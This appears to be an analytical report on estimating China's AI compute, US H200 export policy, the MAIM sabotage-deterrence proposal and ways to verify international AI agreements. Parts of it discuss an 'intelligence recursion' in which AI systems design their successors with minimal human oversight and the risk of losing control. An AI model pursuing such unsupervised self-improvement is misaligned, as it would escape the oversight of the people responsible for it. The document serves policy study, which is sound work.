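Alexandr Wang, then the head of the American data company Scale AI, favoured the first explanation and said on television that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis also arrived at about 50,000 chips, but of several types: roughly 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 of the much slower H20s. At the conversion rate implied by ChinaTalk's figures, that is about half as much compute as Wang's number suggests:

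10,000 + 10,000 + (30,000 × 0.15) = 24,500 H100e

DeepSeek itself reported only that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The run took about 57 days and would have cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. Many people took this as the whole cost of the model, although DeepSeek had said that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. Readers also couldn't tell from these figures how many chips DeepSeek owned, since a company with 50,000 could have used 2,048 for the final run and the rest for experiments and customers.

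The size of DeepSeek's chip stock remains in dispute, as does the share of it that American rules prohibited. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek benefited from computing that an American company paid for, which no count of chips in China would include.

### Missing data or a wrong view of efficiency

Better data on DeepSeek's chips would probably not have prevented the surprise. Observers had little reason to doubt that a Chinese company could get 2,048 H800s, because Nvidia had legally sold China about 116,000 of them. But few people expected a model as good as DeepSeek's V3 from 2,048 chips. V3 matched or beat Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on many tests, although Meta had used 30.8 million GPU hours to train that model, eleven times as many as DeepSeek reported for V3.

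An elevenfold error about efficiency is much larger than the uncertainty about China's chips, since the top of ChinaTalk's range for the whole country is less than three times the bottom. An analyst who knew the exact number of chips but used the wrong estimate of what each could do would still have badly misjudged DeepSeek.

The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece, puts more of the blame on inattention. Chinese media had published flattering profiles of DeepSeek since 2023, SemiAnalysis had written about it several times, and some Pentagon employees reportedly used its chatbot as early as autumn 2024. Yet senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The article concedes that its argument relies partly on hindsight, and some of its clues are weak. For example, it cites DeepSeek's 1,950-square-metre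 office, but many start-ups that never produced a leading model had comparable space. The published papers were a better clue, since V3's technical report came out almost a month before the market fell.

Some people then made the opposite mistake and concluded that chips no longer mattered. Rhodium Group argued that developers would use DeepSeek's methods to build larger models, as they had with earlier improvements, rather than to save on computing. Reasoning models also give better answers when they have more computing time. In December 2025, nearly a year after R1, DeepSeek again named access to compute as its biggest constraint, according to McGuire.

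### Three million H200s

The American debate over H200 sales shows how a choice of estimate can shape a current decision. In December 2025 McGuire considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026. Each counts as one H100e, and ChinaTalk's range for China's stock runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e. The sale would therefore add:

3.0 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 167% at the bottom of the range

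3.0 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 63% at the top

An opponent of the sale would use the lower stock, because it makes the sale look as if it would transform China's position. A supporter would use the higher one and argue that China already has plenty of compute, so a ban mostly costs American companies money. Each can get a convenient answer without disputing any of ChinaTalk's estimates. For example, leaving out rented chips, which are outside China, lowers the central estimate of the stock from 2.8 million to 1.82 million, and the sale would then increase it by 165%.

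The choice of comparison matters even more. Three million H200s are about 3.4 times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output for 2026, but about 9% of the computing power that McGuire expected Nvidia to produce that year. A newspaper reader could see any of these figures without realising that they describe the same sale.

The same estimate can also be used to argue for opposite policies. High estimates of Huawei's strength helped persuade the Trump administration to allow H200 sales. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). But someone who fears China's military could use the same high estimates to argue for tighter controls, and someone who thinks China is hopelessly behind could argue that selling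 it older chips is safe.

Part of McGuire's case doesn't depend on China's existing stock. If four Chinese companies split the three million chips equally, each would get 750,000, enough for a data center nearly three times as powerful as the first Colossus, then the largest in the world. That comparison is already out of date, because Colossus 2 now has about 1.475 million H100e, roughly twice each company's share.

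### Where H200 policy stands

Actual sales have been far smaller than three million. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing H200 export applications one by one and imposed a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the country on their way to China. By May it had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

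By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. Officials had told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese chips for inference. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had an American license for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

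In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The figure came from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. That is about 80,000 chips at around $30,000 each, roughly what Megaspeed paid for H100s in complete servers, or 160,000 at half that price. Nvidia may have recorded other sales in a different quarter or country, the chips may still be unsold, or the sources may be wrong.

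Analysts also have to decide whether to count chips in Hong Kong as being in China. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, but chips sitting in a warehouse there add nothing to the mainland's working compute.

On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The American licensing policy remains in place. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a measure that would bar sales of the more powerful Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months but leave the case-by-case policy for H200s unchanged. It is one of three chip measures that lawmakers agreed to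 attach to the annual defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the bill's text on December 8 and that the House could vote within days.

The halt may make China's compute harder to count, because buyers who can't get enough H200s legally have turned to intermediaries. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about triple the price a year earlier.

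That price also suggests that Chinese companies wanted many more chips than their government would let in. McGuire had called Beijing's earlier refusal of H20s "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", though he also mentioned the possibility that Chinese officials didn't realize how few chips their own industry could make. Either explanation could also account for Beijing's caution about H200s, or Beijing may be accepting a shortage now to give Chinese chipmakers customers. Knowing which explanation was true would have helped American officials predict sales more than an exact count of China's chips.

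### When a better estimate wouldn't change the decision

Some choices come out the same anywhere in the range, and then a more precise estimate is worth little. The size of the sale makes a big difference to whether this is so:

| H200s that reach China | Added to 1.8 million | Added to 2.8 million | Added to 4.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million (McGuire's case) | 167% | 107% | 63% |
| 850,000 (CNAS's maximum under the January rule) | 47% | 30% | 18% |
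| 600,000 (reported in Hong Kong) | 33% | 21% | 13% |
| 200,000 (Beijing's reported limit) | 11% | 7% | 4% |

Suppose officials would refuse any sale that increases China's stock by more than half. At every estimate in the table, they would refuse three million chips and allow 850,000, so a better count would not be worth paying for. If they would refuse only a sale that more than doubles the stock, the count matters a great deal for the largest sale, because they would refuse it if the stock were below 3 million H100e and allow it otherwise, and that threshold is close to the central estimate.

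Economists put a number on this by multiplying the chance of a mistake by its cost. As an invented example, suppose that officials block the three million chips because they believe the central estimate, that there is a 40% chance that the stock is really above 3 million, and that a mistaken refusal would cost the country $10 billion. A perfect count would be worth up to:

0.4 × $10 billion = $4 billion

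Under the stricter rule, the chance that a count would change the decision is zero, and so is its value.

McGuire's conclusion that Huawei was far behind held up despite a large error about quantity. McGuire used a middle forecast of 400,000 chips for 2025 and an aggressive one of 800,000, twice the highest public estimate that McGuire had found. In both cases, Huawei would make only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia. IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in 2025, slightly more than the aggressive forecast, but Huawei's share for 2026 is still only about 4% by Epoch AI's figures.

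People can also agree on the numbers and still disagree about the sale. Huang wanted to keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology, while McGuire wanted to keep Chinese developers short of compute. Even with a perfect count of China's chips, officials would have to decide which aim matters more.

Testing a decision against every value in an estimated range is safe only if the range includes the true value. In February 1960, an official could have tested a decision against every number from 140 to 200 Soviet missiles and found that the answer never changed. In 2002, the same test would have covered every Iraqi stockpile from 100 to 500 tons. The actual number of Soviet missiles was outside the first range, and Iraq had no stockpile.

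## Can deterrence or an agreement work when data centers are hard to see?

A government that fears a rival's AI can threaten to sabotage it, or the two can agree on limits. A threat works only if the rival expects someone to notice what it is doing, and an agreement lasts only if each side can check that the other is keeping it. Outsiders can find most of China's large data centers but know little about what the chips inside are doing, which makes both approaches harder.

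### The sabotage proposal

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply deterrence to superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that a state with sole control of it could dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Either prospect would give rivals a motive to stop a state from building it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, which should discourage it from trying.

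Sabotage would escalate in stages, from covert interference with training to open cyberattacks and, at worst, physical attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these stages to each other in advance. They also want governments to build data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and not to fortify AI projects so heavily that nobody could stop them.

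Nuclear deterrence needs less information than MAIM, because a nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, which would be obvious. Under MAIM, a state acts first, based on its own judgement of what a rival is about to achieve. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their successors with minimal human oversight. They consider it the most plausible way for one state to leap far ahead and a plausible way to lose control of AI.

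### What each side would have to observe

| What a state would need to know about its rival | What outsiders can establish about China |
|---|---|
| Where the large AI data centers are | Many locations, but not whether the list is complete |
| Who uses them | Often only a guess |
| Whether the chips serve customers, train models or do AI research | Very little without a source inside |
| How close a project is to superintelligence | Past progress, from published models |
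| Whether a project has restarted elsewhere after sabotage | Little, if the new site is hidden |

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem in the third row. They want states to be able to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use", so that nobody sabotages a data center that only runs a chatbot. But an intelligence recursion may be especially hard to tell apart from ordinary business. AI systems doing research spend much of their time reading, writing code and answering each other's requests. This is inference, which data centers also run for paying customers. From outside, a hundred thousand copies of a model designing the next model would look much like the same number writing software for banks.

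### The observability objection

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centers are unreliable guides to progress because a new algorithm or a better use of data can matter as much, as DeepSeek's R1 suggested. A breakthrough might also come too fast for a rival to detect it and respond. The work is spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States, and Chinese ones are probably harder for foreign spies to penetrate. Spying can also worsen relations, since an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its secrets too.

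These difficulties could lead to two kinds of mistake. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States responds with sabotage, and China retaliates. In the opposite case, American agencies miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until it is too late. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information that makes its projects look less advanced.

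Even rare false alarms add up, because deterrence has to work for years. Suppose, as an invented example, that each government has a 1% chance per month of wrongly concluding that the other is about to achieve superintelligence. Over five years, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70%

A government that expects to lose everything if it waits will be tempted to act on weak evidence. Not every false alarm would lead to an attack, and officials might discover the mistake in time.

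David Abecassis makes a related criticism in *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants international limits on advanced AI. He argues that the proposal has no clear red line that outsiders could monitor, and that a recursion might take only days or weeks.

### How the proposal's defenders reply

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence. They argue that states would spy on each other and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that agreed stages and regular talks should make the contest less dangerous. They are probably right about the spying. But they don't show that a declared policy of sabotage makes false alarms less likely, and such a policy might make officials quicker to act on one.

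Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. Months might not be enough if the work took place at a hidden site, since Iran's opponents took a year or more to expose Natanz. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that the most advanced projects need data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. This argument is strong if superintelligence needs hundreds of thousands of chips, but weaker if it needs only 10,000 to 100,000, the range that Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might hide.

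Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the American grid. But a vague threshold is much easier to enforce when the forbidden act is obvious. Everyone would know within minutes if the grid failed, whereas a rival could cross a red line on AI research without anyone outside noticing.

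### The CNAS report and the risk of escalation

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers what the United States should do if China seems likely to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks. It recommends that American officials run a scenario exercise on when and how they would try to block a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

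The report's summary and recommendations don't mention military strikes, but OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes them as CNAS's proposal. More careful press accounts of the full report say that its author, Jacob Stokes, asked officials to consider diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options, including preventive strikes, and to weigh the risk of a general war. At an event a week after publication, Stokes said that American agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such extreme steps.

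The report also gives reasons to doubt that an attack would be worthwhile. It finds that AGI wouldn't automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, and that AGI is the overriding aim in Silicon Valley but not in China's AI community. It also says that AGI may not arrive as a single event or in a way outsiders can observe. If so, officials might never get clear evidence that it was time to intervene. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called striking data centers over their possible future use "the height of recklessness".

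Critics of MAIM make similar objections about escalation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could destroy the other's AI industry without nuclear weapons, because it would have to hit hundreds of targets. China's computing does seem widely spread, since Horinger, one of its biggest known sites, has only about 3% of the country's probable total. Mazarr also fears that threats based on such ambiguous evidence would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, stresses that nuclear deterrence had a clear red line, which was a nuclear attack.

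Better defences could make deterrence more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles. A government would then have to choose between doing nothing and committing an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy fortification combined with a refusal to negotiate as confirmation of hostile intent. However, companies also fortify data centers against criminals, foreign spies and ordinary wars.

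Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 gave governments another reason to spread out their data centers. The Intercept (2026) calls these the first deliberate attacks on private data centers in military history, though Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* says the damage in Bahrain may have come from a hit nearby. On March 9, *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urged governments to spread data centers over a wider area. A country that did so would make its AI projects harder to watch and to sabotage, whatever its intentions.

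### What an agreement could verify

An agreement would give governments some of the evidence they can't get by spying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of large-scale AI computing are what the owner says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses, whether at known data centers or hidden ones. Four measures would do much of this work:

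| Measure | Gap it could close | Gap it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Location, owner, size and stated use of sites | Anything the state omits or misdescribes |
| Chip registry | Where newly made chips go | Older chips missing from the first count |
| Inspections | Which chips a declared site has, and perhaps what they do | Sites that nobody declared |
| Protected whistleblowing | Hidden sites and false records | Small, loyal or frightened teams |

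Declarations are easy to make and give inspectors something to check. They can be useful even when a state lies, because a false declaration is itself a violation, and proving the falsehood may be easier than proving what a secret site was for.

A registry would follow each chip from the factory to its data center. Scher and Thiergart suggest starting with a count based on owners' reports and inspections, then using security cameras or the chips' own location signals to make sure none leave. The first count would be the hardest part in China. If China has about 2.5 million H100e, a count that misses 5% would leave out 125,000, more than Epoch AI estimates are at Horinger. Owners of smuggled chips would be unlikely to declare them without an amnesty from Washington. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese chip factories, which keep even their defect rates secret.

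Ordinary inspections could begin as soon as governments agreed to them, because counting chips takes no new technology. Checking what the chips do is harder. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center records its work and inspectors verify enough of it to show that too little computing time remains for a violation. For example, inspectors might repeat part of a declared job in a data center that both sides trust and compare the results.

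The unexplained remainder has to be very small. Suppose inspectors can account for 95% of the work at a site with 100,000 H100s. The time left over in 30 days is:

100,000 × 24 × 30 × 0.05 = 3.6 million chip-hours

That is more than DeepSeek reported for its final V3 run. A recent frontier model needs about 35 million H100-hours if the chips run at 40% of their peak speed. The inspections would therefore prevent a cheat from training one quickly, but it could still do so at this site in around ten months.

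Scher and Thiergart's favoured alternative is to limit how quickly chips can exchange data. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a very slow one to the outside. It could still answer users, because sending text takes little bandwidth, but it would share results with other groups too slowly to help train a large model. Inspectors could check the limit without reading anyone's code. But the group could still run trained models to do AI research, so the limit wouldn't rule out the recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja fear most.

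Whistleblowers are among the few sources that could reveal a hidden site, and relying on them requires no complex technology. Their value depends heavily on how many people know about the site. If each person has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that somebody reports it is 92% for a team of 500 but only 22% for a team of 50. A government would also reduce the odds by choosing people it trusts and threatening those it doesn't. Baker and colleagues propose confidential reports on a narrow set of violations, with protection from state reprisals. China would have to change how it treats citizens who give technical information to foreigners, and inspectors would need a way to notice if a source disappeared.

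Few of the more technical methods are ready. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three based on hardware and three on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence). They think the human layers could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. The hardware layers are probably open to cheating until researchers solve several problems, such as how to build monitoring devices that both governments trust. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend heavily on human sources, who face great danger in China.

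Even if compliance could be verified perfectly, a limit on the size of training runs would become less effective as developers learned to train better models with less computing. By one comparison, DeepSeek reduced the computing needed by a factor of eleven.

Governments may also object that inspections would reveal too much. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable, for example by running it on separate hardware. This might help observers identify who uses a site, but the project a rival fears could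 just as easily belong to a commercial laboratory.

### The Cold War rule on satellites

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with missiles in the 1960s, when Moscow refused inspections on its territory. In 1972 they signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. To verify both, they relied on "national technical means", which were each side's own satellites and other sensors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's use of these systems, as long as it was consistent with international law. They also promised not to deliberately conceal anything in ways that impeded verification, though neither had to change its existing construction practices.

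Later agreements went further. SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never brought into force, barred them from encrypting the data that missiles transmit during test flights if doing so impeded verification. Under START, signed in 1991, one side could ask the other to move mobile missile launchers into the open so that satellites could photograph them.

An equivalent for AI would ban jamming or blinding satellites that observe data centers, and deliberate tricks such as covering cooling equipment to hide it or building dummy cooling units. The exception for existing practices would cause arguments, because some ordinary designs, such as Amazon's, already hide the evidence. A Chinese company that adopted a similar design could truthfully say it was following industry practice.

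The 1972 rule protected neither spies nor intruders in computer networks, and a modern version probably wouldn't either. It also applied only to each state's own sensors. Much of what outsiders know about Chinese computing comes from commercial images, tenders and company databases, so an AI version might include a promise to keep certain records open. The superpowers could agree not to encrypt data from missile tests, but a similar limit would be harder now because no country could run banks or cloud services without encryption.

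American and Soviet negotiators also chose to limit things that satellites could count, such as missile silos, submarines and large radars. An AI agreement on the same principle would have to limit something visible, such as the power supply of large data centers. But Huawei's chips at Horinger need about two and a half times as much electricity as the chips at Colossus 2 for the same peak speed. If both countries had the same limit in megawatts, the United States could have about two and a half times as much compute, and Beijing would surely object.

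### Chinese views on being watched

China wasn't a party to those agreements, and its officials have been wary of foreign verification. When China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, it declared that it opposed any abuse of verification rights to infringe on its sovereignty, including through espionage or human intelligence. That position is compatible with satellites and agreed inspections, but not with national intelligence or whistleblowers who report to foreigners, which are two of the layers that Baker and colleagues propose.

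Chinese diplomats have long argued that transparency about intentions matters more than transparency about numbers, and that a weaker state can't safely reveal as much as a stronger one. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, argued in 2013 that China's deterrent had long rested on uncertainty, because China had few missiles but an attacker couldn't be sure of destroying them all. By this reasoning, a country with far less compute than its rival might think that hiding some of its data centers makes an attack less likely.

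Chinese writers differ about how much is at stake. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), which discusses the military implications, appeared in the Chinese armed forces' newspaper two months after a US congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. This modestly supports Hendrycks and Khoja's assumption that Chinese analysts are alert to the subject, though a newspaper article does not establish official policy. *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (Lu, 2026) presents the two countries as taking different routes. If that is right, Americans who assume that Chinese construction mirrors their own race may mistake it for a bid for dominance.

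According to CNAS, the leaders of the two governments discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

### When visibility steadies relations

Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do. More openness would give both a shared picture of the risks. Experience with the first Corona satellites supports this view. American estimates of Soviet missiles fell after the satellites flew, which removed a fear that had driven American policy for four years.

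The same knowledge can make an attack more tempting and alarm the weaker side. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, American officials studied a surprise strike on the Soviet Union's nuclear forces, which they now knew to be small and vulnerable. According to the study, surviving Soviet weapons might still kill millions of Americans, and Kennedy never adopted the plan. In October a senior Pentagon official publicly described how far ahead the United States was. Many historians think Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly to correct this imbalance.

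A simple calculation shows why visibility can work both ways. An attack looks worthwhile to a government if:

chance that the threat is real × chance that the attack stops it × harm avoided > cost of the attack

Suppose officials think a rival's superintelligence would be ten times as bad as the war that an attack might cause. If they think an attack has a 50% chance of success, they will favour it once they are more than 20% sure that the threat is real. If they know enough about the project's location to think success is 90% likely, they need to be only about 11% sure. If they know so little that success seems only 20% likely, they need to be 50% sure.

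Knowing where a data center is makes attacking it more attractive, but a government is less likely to attack by mistake if it also knows what the data center is used for. Outsiders currently know more about where China's data centers are than about what they do. Satellite images show a data center's location and cooling equipment, but they can't show that its chips are only answering customers' questions. More of these images would do little to calm a frightened government, though they might help it notice a large project earlier.

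Deterrence and agreements also depend heavily on what each side expects to gain from AGI. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Kreps and colleagues) includes an argument that the first country to use AGI in war would gain less than many people expect, because its opponents would adapt. Leaders who believed this would have less reason to hide their projects or attack someone else's. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that AGI wouldn't let a country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear opponent, but Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of such an advantage could be enough to cause a war.

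Whether deterrence or an agreement can work also depends on whether the watched state could survive an attack. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make such attacks pointless by hiding, dispersing and hardening their own systems. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend greater resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Greater resilience conflicts directly with MAIM, which needs each side's projects to stay visible and vulnerable. Mazarr also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about China's AI programs. If both countries followed his plan, each would search harder for the other's systems while hiding its own better. He thinks this is tolerable because he expects progress to be gradual, so that no single secret would be decisive. If a sudden leap is possible,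 the hidden sites would be much more dangerous.

Backup capacity causes less conflict than secrecy. A country that can lose a data center and carry on elsewhere can risk revealing where that data center is, and the backup sites don't have to be secret either. Backup sites would still make sabotage less effective, so Hendrycks and colleagues could object to them too.

By 1972 the superpowers had found a partial way around this tension. Satellites could count missile submarines in the shipyards, but neither side could reliably find them at sea, so each knew the size of the other's fleet without being able to destroy it. An AI agreement could aim for something similar. Scher and Thiergart note that location signals might reveal only a chip's general location, and Baker and colleagues want inspectors to check how chips are used without seeing the owner's models or data. A rival could then confirm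 that a registered chip was in the right region and doing permitted work, without learning its address. The comparison fails when inspectors need to visit, because a data center, unlike a submarine, can't move after they leave.
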